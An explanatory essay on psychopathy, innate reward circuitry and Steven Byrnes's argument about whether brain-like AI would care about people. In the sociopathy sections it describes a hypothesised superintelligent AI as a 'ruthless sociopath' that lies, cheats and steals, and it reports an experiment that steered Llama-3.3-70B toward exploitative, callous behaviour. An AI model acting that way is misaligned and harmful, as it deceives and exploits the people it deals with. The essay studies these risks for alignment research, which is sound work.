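# Psychopathy, brain lesions and the sensitivity of human values to changes in innate circuitry

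## Innate drives, learning and the question of how robust human caring is

Most people care about at least some others for their own sake. They want a friend to recover from an illness even if the recovery brings them nothing. A minority seem to lack this concern. People with psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and usually impulsive antisocial conduct, may understand others well and still treat them as tools. Others lose their concern in adulthood, after a frontal lobe injury or during dementia. Neurologists, psychologists and geneticists study these cases mostly for clinical and legal reasons, but the cases also bear on how much of a person's inborn make-up, or of the brain tissue that carries it, has to change before caring disappears.

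The robustness of human caring matters in practice to some AI safety researchers. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into the field, works on "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical general AI that would learn roughly as the brain does, steered by a reward function that programmers write. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he takes the innate drives behind human compassion as a starting point for that function, though he would leave out some human drives and warns that the rest may work differently in a machine with no human body or upbringing. An approximate copy of these drives is unlikely to produce a caring AI if slight faults in them routinely make people callous. Its prospects look better if people come to care despite a good deal of interference, at least as far as the human evidence goes.

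### From rewards to values

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to favour those that increase a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that calculates this number. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward function returns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The function contains nothing about sacrifices or control of the centre. AlphaZero learns to use these because they help it win.

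In Byrnes's account, people acquire values in a similar way. The genome largely specifies innate reward circuitry, which makes some experiences, such as sweetness, pain, warmth and perhaps the sight of a friendly face, good or bad before any learning. Learning then builds concepts, habits and goals on top. The value generator is the combination of innate drives and learning processes that produces a person's values. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes (2026) sharply distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals such as getting out of debt. A genome cannot contain a rule about debt because each person has to learn the concept, and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent it.

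If the innate circuits have no concept of debt or of a colleague, the theory must explain how such things can come to feel good or bad. Byrnes proposes, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains, that some circuits learn to predict what the innate circuits are about to do, using whatever learned patterns help. Once the prediction is reliable, the learned pattern can set off the innate reaction by itself, so a blunder in front of an admired scientist produces shame although nothing innate represents "scientist". The essay supports the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

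A child of about one finds her baby brother's crying unpleasant before anyone has taught her to. When she pats him or fetches a toy, the crying sometimes stops, and the relief reinforces what she did. Over months she comes to think of him as someone with feelings, and the thought of him hurt becomes unpleasant even when he is silent or in another room. Praise, family rules and her idea of herself as a kind sister also come to encourage this behaviour. By ten she may value kindness for its own sake and be kind to people she has never heard cry.

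Researchers have tested parts of this sequence separately, and the evidence is uneven. In *Contagious Crying Revisited*, Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025) played 313 infants aged 10 to 11 months in Uganda and the United Kingdom minute-long clips of crying, laughter, babbling and an artificial siren with the same pattern of loudness as the crying. A thermal camera recorded the temperature of each infant's nose, which shifts with emotional arousal. Crying produced larger temperature shifts and stronger visible reactions than the siren did. Laughter also produced larger temperature shifts than the siren, so the thermal result by itself shows arousal rather than distress. The evidence for distress therefore depends on the visible reactions, which were stronger to crying than to laughter.

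The contrary view is that children simply dislike the noise of crying. In *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, Ruffman and colleagues compared crying with acoustically matched white noise and found that two-year-olds had similar, mildly negative reactions to both. Vreden, Renner and colleagues suggest that the minute-long clips gave those toddlers time to calm themselves, but the clips in their own study were also a minute long.

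On either reading, the child has an aversive experience from which learning can start. The readings differ in what she is likely to learn, because a child who merely dislikes the noise can solve her problem by leaving the room. *An fNIRS Investigation of Masculinity, Femininity, and Sex on Nonparents' Empathic Response* notes a similar uncertainty about adults, who may soothe a baby out of empathy or just to end the crying.

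Comforting develops later than distress, and slowly. In *Early empathy development* (2025), Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues had an adult pretend to get hurt in front of 44 infants in Uganda and 49 in the United Kingdom. At nine months, 16% of the Ugandan infants and 9% of the British infants comforted their mothers; at 18 months, 37% and 25% did. Far fewer comforted an experimenter. Infants who looked concerned at nine months were no more likely to comfort at 18 months. This is evidence against a smooth path from early feeling to later kindness, but it is weak because it is a null result from fewer than a hundred infants. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports observations outside the laboratory in which children under three were mostly indifferent when they heard a classmate cry.

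*Developing kind emotions in caring environments* reports that older and younger siblings influence each other's empathy over 18 months, and that warmth between them is associated with more empathy and conflict with less. Shared genes and shared parents could also explain these correlations.

### Knowing, feeling, caring and behaving well

People use "empathy" for several things that can occur without one another, and interpreting much of the evidence on psychopathy and brain damage depends on distinguishing them. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Caring values are a lasting motivation to promote others' welfare for its own sake. Good behaviour is conduct that benefits others or spares them harm, whatever the reason for it.

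*The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) describes cases in which people understand another person's needs or feelings but don't help. A passer-by can see that a homeless man needs money and give him none. A sadist understands how the victim feels, enjoys it, and uses that understanding to be cruel. Sharing another person's feelings doesn't guarantee help either. An observer who catches someone's distress and mistakes it for her own has reason to escape the situation rather than help. Psychologists call this personal distress and distinguish it from empathic concern, which *The influence of empathic concern on prosocial behavior in children* defines as other-oriented sympathy for someone in trouble.

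Good behaviour is the easiest of the four to observe but the hardest to interpret. Someone who carries a stranger's suitcase off a train may want to help, to get a date or to steal the suitcase. Experiments can narrow down the motive. Jensen and colleagues describe a study that used pupil size to measure arousal in two-year-olds, and concluded that the children chiefly wanted to see a person helped, no matter who helped. A child who wanted credit or a returned favour should have wanted to do the helping herself. A person who cares may also fail to behave well, because they misjudge what would help or cannot hold back an impulse.

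A simulation makes the gap between knowing and caring exact. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, modelled two agents, each with an energy level that is either high or low. At every step a high level has a one-in-ten chance of dropping. Only one agent has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. Its reward is the fall in its "drive", a number D that grows as its energy departs from the desired level:

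reward = β × (D before − D after), where β is a positive constant.

When D covered only the agent's own energy, it almost never passed food. Yoshida and Man then gave it its partner's energy level as an additional input. It still let the partner starve. What changed the behaviour was a second term in the drive:

D = D(self) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5.

Now the agent shared its food, and both agents stayed fed. An agent that had the added coupling term but couldn't see its partner's state gave food indiscriminately, while one that had the term and could see the state gave more selectively, when its partner was low. In a harder version, where agents had to infer a partner's state from its outward "expression", pairs survived for about 350 steps with knowledge of the partner's state alone, about 2,150 with the coupling alone and up to about 2,800 with both.

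The rules of the game nearly guarantee this result, since Yoshida and Man show that under them sharing never benefits an agent that tracks only its own energy. The result is best read as a proof that knowing about a need does not supply a motive to meet it, and it is little evidence of how people work. The added term, which Yoshida and Man call affective empathy, makes the partner's state register as the agent's own and also makes the agent act on it. The simulation therefore separates knowing from caring but not feeling from caring, and in people feeling and caring may well have different causes.

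### Where the drives and the learning might be

Byrnes divides the brain into regions that start life with useful contents and regions that have to learn them. He estimates that more than 90% of its volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala. The hypothalamus and brainstem hold the innate drives and send reward signals to the rest. One of his examples is that mice flee from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. He argues that the genome could not wire this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex has yet to learn its patterns and no gene can specify which neurons will store this one. The reaction depends instead on a separate visual system in the brainstem.

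This map places the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on the learned side. Neurologists associate the region with valuing options and making social decisions. If the map is right, damage there disrupts learned valuation but leaves the innate drives in place, so it does not test the effect of altering the drives themselves.

Chen and Macosko offer cellular evidence for the same division. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring deep structures, whereas the cortex and cerebellum have huge numbers of cells but relatively few types. This is roughly what one would expect if the genome specifies many particular drives in the deep regions and a general-purpose learning system elsewhere. Their review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and because they credit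 Byrnes with the idea and with help in the writing, it is not independent support for his reading. The atlases are independent of him, but a variety of cell types is evidence of detailed genetic specification, which a region could need for swallowing and breathing as much as for reward. Chen and Macosko also cite more direct support from experiments in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, nausea or something like the experience of isolation.

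The boundary is open to dispute in several places, and the amygdala is the most important for the study of psychopathy. Byrnes assigns it to the learning side. Chen and Macosko do not list it on either side, and they add the pallidum, another deep structure, to the innate side. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, attribute many automatic processes to the amygdala, including fear, vigilance and the evaluation of faces. This fits the common view that parts of it produce innate reactions, but automatic processes can also be learned, such as a practised driver's braking.

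The roles of the innate and learning parts of the brain also overlap. The genome sets the architecture and learning rules of the cortex, and Chen and Macosko note that the innate circuits themselves change the strength of competing drives at puberty and as body fat and social dominance change. Critics may also see a resemblance to the "triune brain", the discredited theory that a mammalian brain grew around a reptilian one. Byrnes acknowledges the resemblance but rejects the theory. He divides the brain by function, and he points out that the earliest vertebrates already had both parts.

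### Three ways for a change to be small

A generator of values is robust if it still produces caring values under most disturbances, and fragile if small changes stop it from doing so. Sensitivity is the ratio of the change in a person's or an agent's values to the change in the generator, so it depends on the unit used to measure that change.

The number of altered genes is an unreliable measure of how large a change to innate circuitry is. A single altered gene may disable a protein in every cell that uses it, while hundreds of altered genes may together shift a drive only slightly.

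A lesion that destroys a tiny share of the brain can destroy a very large share of the cells that do a particular job. Chen and Macosko point out that many innate cell types are rare, so a population of a few thousand neurons could lose 30% of its members, enough to cause symptoms, when only a few hundred cells die. Ordinary counting methods would miss a loss of that size. In the hippocampus, which has many copies of each cell type, losing 20 to 30% of the relevant neurons also produces detectable symptoms, but it involves vastly more cells.

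A change can also be measured by how many terms and parameters of a reward function it alters, which is the natural unit for a programmer. In the food-sharing simulation, deleting one term ended all helping. Reversing the sign of w, a change of one character, would reward the agent for its partner's hunger, as Jensen and colleagues describe in sadists. Yoshida and Man compared w = 0.5 with no coupling and tested no values in between, so they did not test what happens when the term is present but has the wrong strength.

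The same change can be small on one of the three measures and large on another. If a few thousand neurons in the hypothalamus carried the whole of an innate response to other people's distress, a very small stroke that destroyed them would alter no genes and very little tissue, but it would delete an entire term. Human caring could therefore be robust to changes that are small in genes but fragile to changes that are small in terms, especially if development buffers genetic disturbances (biologists call this canalization) and a program has no equivalent. Reports that caring survives "small" changes, or collapses after them, are hard to interpret unless they specify how size is measured.

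The available human evidence varies different parts of the generator, and at different times of life.

| Kind of evidence | What varies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Development: psychopathy, early brain damage, congenital conditions | Drives, tissue or learning before values have formed | The original change is often unknown or affects much else |
| Adult tissue: injury, dementia | Brain tissue after values have formed | Tests whether values survive, not whether they would have arisen |
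| Genes: twin, adoption and genome-wide studies | Inherited differences between people | Most differences are slight, and their effect on drives is unknown |
| Whole population: how common severe lack of caring is | Every ordinary disturbance at once | Depends on where one draws the line for "severe" |

The last difficulty is real, because caring comes in degrees. Sonne and Gash place humanity on a single-peaked curve from extreme selfishness to extreme selflessness, with callous psychopaths at one end and people who run great risks for strangers at the other. They propose this curve but did not plot it from measurements.

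None of this evidence comes from directly changing a term in the human reward function, since nobody can yet write that function down. Drawing conclusions about a programmer's error from studies of patients or twins therefore requires a hypothesis about which circuits compute which rewards.

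## Proposed reward circuits for sympathy and approval, and what sociopathy is taken to show

Byrnes, now a research fellow at Astera, has been publishing his hypothesis in instalments since 2024. It describes a small, mostly conjectural circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that would make other people's pleasure and pain rewarding or aversive. He also uses it to explain sociopaths, his word for people who lack concern for others, and he takes them to show what a capable mind does when these rewards are weak.

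### How the brain might read another person's feelings

The circuit has to overcome the difficulty raised earlier, that innate circuits have no built-in link to learned concepts. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem. For example, hearing that Xiu finds you cute may feel very different from hearing that Fang does, even though both pieces of news are made up of the same sorts of learned pattern. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), the post in which Byrnes first laid out the circuit, proposes a solution in four steps.

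Byrnes's proposal starts with inborn detectors in the brainstem that respond to crude signs of another human, such as a face, gait or voice. When one of them fires, it turns on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). Learned predictors, like those in the earlier example of the admired scientist, can then turn on the flag in more situations, such as when someone only thinks about an absent friend.

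The third step concerns attention. Suppose a man is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of his vision. If his predictors learned from whatever he was thinking about, they would associate Taylor Swift with alarm. Byrnes proposes that an orienting reflex first forces his attention onto the spider, and that innate circuits turn learning up or down depending on where his attention is.

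In the last step, the same kind of control lets the innate circuits detect another person's feelings. Suppose a woman is looking at her boss, Zoe, who seems tense. When the conspecific flag comes on, it briefly cuts the woman's attention to her own bodily sensations. For a fraction of a second, her body no longer constrains her cortex's learned models of feelings like stress and pain, so they settle on whatever fits her other thoughts, which in this case is stress. A predictor that learned from her own stress then gives its usual output, and because the flag is on, the innate circuits treat that output as information about Zoe. Learning in this predictor is off at that moment. Otherwise the predictor would gradually stop responding to Zoe's stress, because no stress of the woman's own follows from it.

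Byrnes concedes that "empathy" is a generous word for this. The readout is very short and does not have to involve trying to take Zoe's perspective. It also covers only feelings, since the innate circuits could not use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

### Four rewards from one circuit

The reward itself depends on three quantities. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simplified version fits on one line:

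reward = a × f × p

Here p is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) the other person seems. The factor f is an innate friend-or-enemy signal, positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The factor a is the momentary jump in physiological arousal on noticing the person, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. The product is incomplete, since Byrnes thinks that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself and that crossing from friend to enemy changes more than the sign.

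When f is positive, a friend's pleasure feels good and a friend's pain feels bad, which over time produces compassion. When f is negative, the same circuit makes an enemy's pain feel good. The variable f plays the same role as the coupling weight w in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing simulation, except that f changes with experience. It rises for someone who brings you food when you are hungry and falls for a sister who keeps voting for sushi when you want pizza. Byrnes expects many other innate circuits to affect f but does not claim to know what they are. Arousal explains why a boss's mood can matter more to you than a neighbour's, even if both are friends.

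In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the occasions when the circuit fires by whether the other person counts as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them happy and free of pain | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
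| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

One circuit covers all four clusters of situations. The right-hand column needs no extra circuitry, because the inborn detectors respond strongly to eye contact, a face turning towards you and someone saying "hey", all of which happen when the other person is thinking about you. So a child who often gets a reward when her father looks at her and smiles will come to want his approval as well as his happiness.

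If one circuit drives both sympathy and the wish for approval, the two should rise and fall together across people. Byrnes's impression is that they vary somewhat independently, which he attributes to differences in what triggers the circuit. For example, a woman who barely reacts to people at a distance, but does react when someone looks her in the eye, will get most of her training in approval. He predicts that people with low arousal will have a high ratio of status-seeking to compassion, but has not checked this. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute because the theory can then fit either a strong or a weak correlation.

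Even a working circuit doesn't guarantee care. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to fire at someone's suffering: you don't think about them, you don't see them as a person, you see them as an enemy, they seem unimportant, or you wrongly believe they are fine. Because another's pain is unpleasant, the reward gives people a motive to bring about one of these conditions, most simply by looking away. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is part of what keeps them from doing so, because people enjoy imagining themselves as visibly compassionate. It is debatable whether help given for that reason counts as caring for another's sake.

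### Which parts have neural support

Byrnes is sure of the inborn detectors and learned predictors and fairly comfortable with the parts about attention and brief simulation, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best".

The direct neural evidence covers only some of the components, and much of it comes from animals. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes claims that rodent studies have clearly established that groups of hypothalamic neurons can coordinate innate social reactions. He bases his model of what such a group might do on hunger, where one population of hypothalamic cells produces the sensation, makes getting food rewarding, and lowers fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. He expects similar populations to exist for social drives. For arousal, he points to the locus coeruleus. This cluster has about 30,000 neurons in humans,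 and its activity can rise and fall within half a second.

Nobody has found the neurons for the flag or the friend-or-enemy signal, but Byrnes guesses that both are in the medial hypothalamus. One study he cites gives the proposal some indirect behavioural support: rats freed trapped rats only when they were on friendly terms with them. He admits that a simpler mechanism could explain such helping, such as rats finding other rats' happy squeaks rewarding. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike. As one experiment, he suggests locating an inborn face detector, tracing its outputs and studying their targets one by one.

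### What Byrnes infers from sociopaths

Byrnes thinks that antisocial personality disorder, the psychiatric diagnosis closest to sociopathy, covers at least two groups. Some people have the diagnosis because they have something like an anger disorder. Others, whom he calls sociopaths, have chronically low physiological arousal. In the formula above, a low value of *a* shrinks all four social rewards. Hunger, pain and most other drives are not multiplied by *a*, so they keep their normal strength.

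The theory accounts for some familiar features of sociopathy. The psychologist Martha Stout regards habitually seeking pity as a telltale sign. Byrnes suggests that most people dislike the loss of esteem that comes with being pitied, whereas someone with very weak Approval Reward gets the benefits of pity without minding that loss. Many sociopaths do seek status, which seems to contradict the theory. Byrnes answers that they seek dominance, which comes from a separate "drive to feel feared" that may be strong in some of them. They could also want admiration as a means to something else. These additions are plausible, but testing a theory that can add a drive for each exception requires measuring the drives independently.

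Byrnes draws his lesson for AI from high-functioning sociopaths, who are intelligent and can be very skilled with people. He compares learning to predict and manipulate a person to learning to handle a car engine, which requires no fondness for the engine. He concludes that social instincts supply motives but are not needed for competence, and that an AI that learns by reinforcement will lack kindness unless its reward function contains something that produces it. Unless someone invents new techniques, he expects superintelligent AI to be what the dialogue *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* calls a "ruthless sociopath": willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies.

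The inference is weaker for humans than for AI. Byrnes says he has low confidence in the arousal theory, and he allows that many root causes in different parts of the brain could all lead to low arousal. He has cited reports that a low resting heart rate in youth predicts violent crime, and that a stimulant improved the behaviour of very callous children. But violent crime is a poor proxy for not caring, and a stimulant can improve behaviour by helping a child concentrate. When a commenter asked whether researchers should look for the difference in the brain's reward circuitry, Byrnes replied that reward was central to how sociopathy works but that the original fault might well lie elsewhere.

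That concession matters for the question of fragility because, if low arousal is the cause, a sociopath may have every social term of the reward function intact and just one general-purpose setting too low. Arousal also affects attention and learning, so a child with low arousal may get weaker rewards from the same playground experiences and also learn less from them. Sociopathy would then not show whether the weaker rewards or the reduced learning accounts for the missing concern.

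Too strong a response to others' distress may also fail. In a discussion with a reader who reported little concern for others after a very emotional childhood, Byrnes compared another's distress to litter in a park, where people pick up one piece but walk away from a dumpster's worth. If he is right, the multiplier works only within a certain range, with indifference below it and avoidance above it. It would be useful to know how wide that range is.

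### A missing ability or an unusual setting

Cameron Berg, an AI researcher who studied cognitive science at Yale, drew on experimental research to reach a related position. His *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022) proposes that researchers identify the computations behind human prosocial behaviour and build refined versions into AI. In a follow-up essay on the forum LessWrong, he described psychopathy as the failure that designers have to avoid.

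Berg divides psychopathy into two clusters, emotional detachment and antisocial behaviour. He argues that the first comes largely from not taking other people's perspectives automatically and the second largely from learning poorly from punishment, basing each claim on one laboratory study of offenders. He therefore advises against ever building an AI agent that lacks either ability. He wants designers to train models of what people value, feed the models' predictions into every decision that affects someone, and give the agent no way to switch this off.

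Byrnes objected in the comments to words such as "deficit" and "impaired". He wrote that if most people enjoy scary films and he does not, his brain need not be broken; he may have an unusual setting on a dial that everyone has. The same could be true of the two abilities. Most people may take others' perspectives automatically because they have found it pleasant since childhood and formed a habit, while psychopaths find it dull. A psychopath who loses points in a punishment task may care less about losing them, or prefer having fun to scoring well. A child who doesn't find rejection by playmates unpleasant will not learn from it, however well he can learn. Byrnes predicted that a psychopath raised with only rewards and no punishment would still be a psychopath.

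Berg and Byrnes disagree about whether perspective-taking or reward comes first causally, and the answer changes what a designer should do. If perspective-taking comes first, forcing an AI to model people's reactions does much to make it sympathetic. If reward comes first, modeling alone does little, as when the agent in the food-sharing simulation saw its partner's hunger and let the partner starve. Berg's proposal does include a motive, since he assumes that the agent assigns a low value to making someone sad, but Byrnes thinks that assumption needs explaining.

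In a later experiment, described in *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) identified features in the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct associated with Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and amplified them. On new behavioural scenarios the model became far more exploitative, aggressive and callous, while its cognitive empathy remained intact. This supports the claim that a capable system can understand people and still be callous towards them. It is weak evidence about reward circuits, because the model learned from human writing, which includes many descriptions of clever, callous people.

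### The case that values are mostly learned

The blogger Jacob Cannell gives learning a much larger role. Byrnes has argued with him in several comment threads, as he recounts in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. Cannell holds that one general learning system explains most of the brain, and that its main motives are curiosity and "empowerment". He defines empowerment as maximising the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of the world, which roughly means maximising how much its choices determine what happens next. On his view, a child who has learned that other people exist then wants influence over them, so the desire for status needs no special circuit. Hunger and thirst matter less because they are soon satisfied. He sees values as cultural concepts that people absorb, and thinks an AI raised on human experience would absorb them too.

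Cannell and Byrnes disagree mostly about how many social drives there are besides altruism, and their views on altruism itself are closer. Cannell puts altruism in a category of its own, accepts that it is partly innate, and describes it as mixing other agents' goals into one's own. He agrees that a capable agent could lack it, and thinks it "probably more inherently fragile" than curiosity or empowerment. Byrnes's general test for arguments that an AI will pick up human morality is to ask whether they would also apply to sociopaths, who often understand honour perfectly well but aren't motivated by it.

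Another commenter argued that kindness might come from the training data, especially if an AI trains among other agents with whom it can gain by cooperating. The commenter compared this to a small language model that learns to tell stories from examples, though nothing in its code is about storytelling. Byrnes answered that AlphaZero would not become kind if it had other agents around. The commenter fairly objected that Go is a poor test because it is a zero-sum game. Byrnes's better example is the craft brewer, who can work with yeast for years, to the benefit of both, without feeling anything for it.

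The blogger nostalgebraist puts the point about cooperation more strongly, in a passage Byrnes quotes in *Response to nostalgebraist*. He cannot imagine highly intelligent beings failing to notice that constant betrayal leaves them all worse off. Byrnes replies that cooperation does not require kindness, and that agents who cooperate because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does. A commenter on Berg's proposal raised a similar worry about people, asking whether human kindness is stable only because most of us live among others of roughly equal power.

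The post *niceness is unnatural* rejects a stronger version of the learned view, in which a young mind that gains from playing nicely and suffers for crossing others might make kindness one of its core goals, and so learn to really care through practice. Sociopaths are relevant because they also grow up among people who reward kindness and punish cruelty, yet they don't learn to care. But if they are less sensitive to those rewards and punishments, they did not effectively have the same training. Another commenter told Berg that he was underrating the thirty to fifty years of judging, negotiating and caring that go into a trustworthy adult. Berg answered that young children and chimpanzees already help others, so experience may refine something already present.

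Another view is that any brain built like ours develops empathy by default. *Against empathy-by-default* quotes the argument that brains learn to predict reward from rich patterns in the cortex, and that because the pattern for another person's pain resembles the pattern for one's own, the prediction carries over. Byrnes accepts the resemblance but expects this effect to fade, because another person's pain isn't followed by the reward signal that follows one's own, and a brain that keeps learning will learn the difference. This is why it is important in his own circuit that learning switches off at the right moment.

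These replies all concern agents that get their goals from a reward function. Language models get much of their behaviour by imitating people, and Byrnes grants that they act, to some extent, as if they wanted approval. He takes no position on whether they will still act this way as they become more capable.

### From sociopathy to fragile values

Byrnes uses sociopaths to argue that caring requires the right rewards. A further claim is that caring is fragile, so an approximate copy of those rewards would probably fail. The full argument for fragility needs six premises.

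1. Some people understand others well but have little lasting concern for their welfare. Clinical assessments and laboratory experiments with psychopaths can test this. Not everyone accepts the category: Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, discusses the argument of Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen that there are no psychopaths.
2. Their upbringing does not explain the lack. Twin and adoption studies can separate inherited differences from family environment, at least for people within the ordinary range of upbringings.
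3. The cause is a weakness in innate social rewards, and not a fault in learning. The best evidence would be measurements of how very young children respond to others' distress, followed by a check on who later becomes callous. People born without one ingredient of empathy also bear on it. Adult damage to the vmPFC is less useful if, as Byrnes supposes, that region belongs to the learned side.
4. The underlying change is small. Genetic studies and the size of early brain injuries can test this, provided that the researcher states whether "small" refers to genes, tissue or terms in the reward function.
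5. Changes of that size usually remove caring. This requires finding people who have the same changes and counting how many of them still care. The frequency of severe callousness in the whole population gives a rougher check.
6. A programmer's errors would resemble these changes in kind and size, and nothing in the AI's training would make up for them. Experiments on artificial agents with deliberately altered rewards could test this. Studies of patients could not do so alone.

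Byrnes needs only the first three for his claim about people, plus the assumption that the AI learns as people do. The fragility argument depends on the fourth and fifth. Sociopaths are a poor sample for testing the fifth, because looking for a cause only among people who lack concern for others misses everyone who had the same cause and turned out kind.

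## Experiments and brain scans of people with psychopathy

Any argument based on psychopaths depends on how researchers decide who counts as one. Most use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed in his work with prisoners. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores each of 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30, but this is a convention. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites statistical work in which psychopathic traits varied continuously across the general population.

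Most of the items fall into two factors. Factor 1 has an interpersonal facet, which includes pathological lying, and an affective facet, which includes shallow emotion and lack of empathy. Factor 2 covers an impulsive, irresponsible lifestyle and antisocial conduct, including the variety of a person's crimes.

The affective facet comes closest to measuring a lack of caring values, but it has only four items. Someone could score zero on all four and still total 32 from the other items, although this would be very unusual because the facets tend to occur together. Conversely, a remorseless and manipulative accountant with a steady job and no convictions gets at most 16 points from Factor 1 and may score well below the cut-off.

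According to Song and colleagues, the psychologists Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke argue that antisocial behaviour is better understood as a consequence of psychopathy than as part of it. Callousness is a disposition that may or may not lead to the acts people are convicted of. The objection affects almost everything below, because most of the experiments compare prisoners with high psychopathy scores to prisoners with low ones. Differences between the groups could come from impulsiveness, drug use or a lifetime of fights as well as from callousness. Studies of children partly avoid this problem by measuring callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion). Between a quarter and a half of children with conduct disorders have these traits.

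### Four faults that could produce indifference

In Byrnes's formula, the innate reward for others' happiness is *a* × *f* × *p*, where *a* is arousal, *f* is a friend-or-enemy signal and *p* is a "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A person could lack concern for others because this reward is missing (the whole product is deleted), is weak (*a* is small) or has the wrong sign (*f* is negative towards nearly everyone). The reward could also work normally but rarely fire, because the person seldom attends to what others feel and *p* is therefore off most of the time. These four explanations lead to different predictions.

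| Fault | Reaction to another's distress | Reaction when told to feel with the person | Being cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reward | None | None | Neutral |
| Weak reward | Slight | Slight | Slightly unpleasant |
| Reversed reward | Pleasure | Pleasure | Enjoyable |
| Lack of attention | Usually none | Ordinary distress | Unpleasant once noticed |

Real people may have a mixture. A weak reward and a lack of attention are especially hard to separate if, as Byrnes suggested to Berg, people make a habit of attending to others because they find it rewarding.

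### Moral knowledge and mind-reading

A simpler possibility is that psychopaths do not know that hurting people is wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked psychopathic and non-psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals about moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. Most people think that hitting would still be wrong if the rules allowed it, but that talking would not. The psychopaths drew little distinction between the two and, surprisingly, treated conventional transgressions as if they were moral ones. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the non-psychopathic patients did when explaining why an act was wrong.

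Men who hope for release have a reason to condemn every act they are asked to judge. To counter this, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told offenders in a 2012 study how many of the listed acts most people consider wrong regardless of the rules, so that condemning all of them could not produce a good score. Total PCL-R scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, though some components of the score did. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues had found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Lenzen and colleagues cite that study to support the view that psychopaths can tell right from wrong but do not act on it.

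These experiments make moral ignorance an unlikely explanation. They do little to show which of the four faults is responsible, because a person with any of them could give the right verdict without caring about the victim. Only Blair's observation about victims' welfare is relevant to choosing among them, and a missing or weak reward would explain it as well as a lack of attention would.

Psychopaths might also be worse at inferring what other people think and feel, an ability that psychologists call "theory of mind" and that largely overlaps with cognitive empathy. Song and colleagues pooled 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tasks. The correlation was −0.126, so psychopathic traits account for about 1.6% of the variation in performance. Other meta-analyses found much larger deficits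 in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.21), depression (0.28) and schizophrenia (about 0.5). Among people in prisons and psychiatric institutions, the correlation with psychopathic traits was −0.107, with a margin of error that included zero.

On average, psychopaths can understand other minds but are not unusually good at it. Individual studies often disagree, which is expected because the typical study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect this small. For particular traits, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since people who score high on meanness have sometimes done better than others. Some psychopaths may still read people very well, and a few such cases would be enough to show that a capable mind can understand others without caring about them.

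Psychopaths are also somewhat worse at recognising emotions, a more basic skill. A 2012 meta-analysis by Amy Dawel and colleagues, which Song and colleagues summarise, found impaired recognition of other people's emotions, mostly from faces. A fault only in the response to distress should mainly impair recognition of fear and sadness. The impairment was more general, so poor attention to faces explains it better than a fault in one particular reward.

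### Empathy on request

If the trouble is a lack of attention, psychopaths should react more normally when someone directs their attention to another person's feelings. *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 control subjects. In a brain scanner, the participants watched clips of two hands interacting emotionally. They also experienced similar interactions themselves, so that the researchers could identify the brain regions involved in the first-hand experience. The psychopathic group activated those regions less than the controls did when simply watching, but the difference became much smaller when the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the clips.

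This is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of the underlying response. But the sample was small, and a brain pattern that resembles one's own experience is not the same as concern. An actor, for example, can summon a character's grief on request without caring about the audience.

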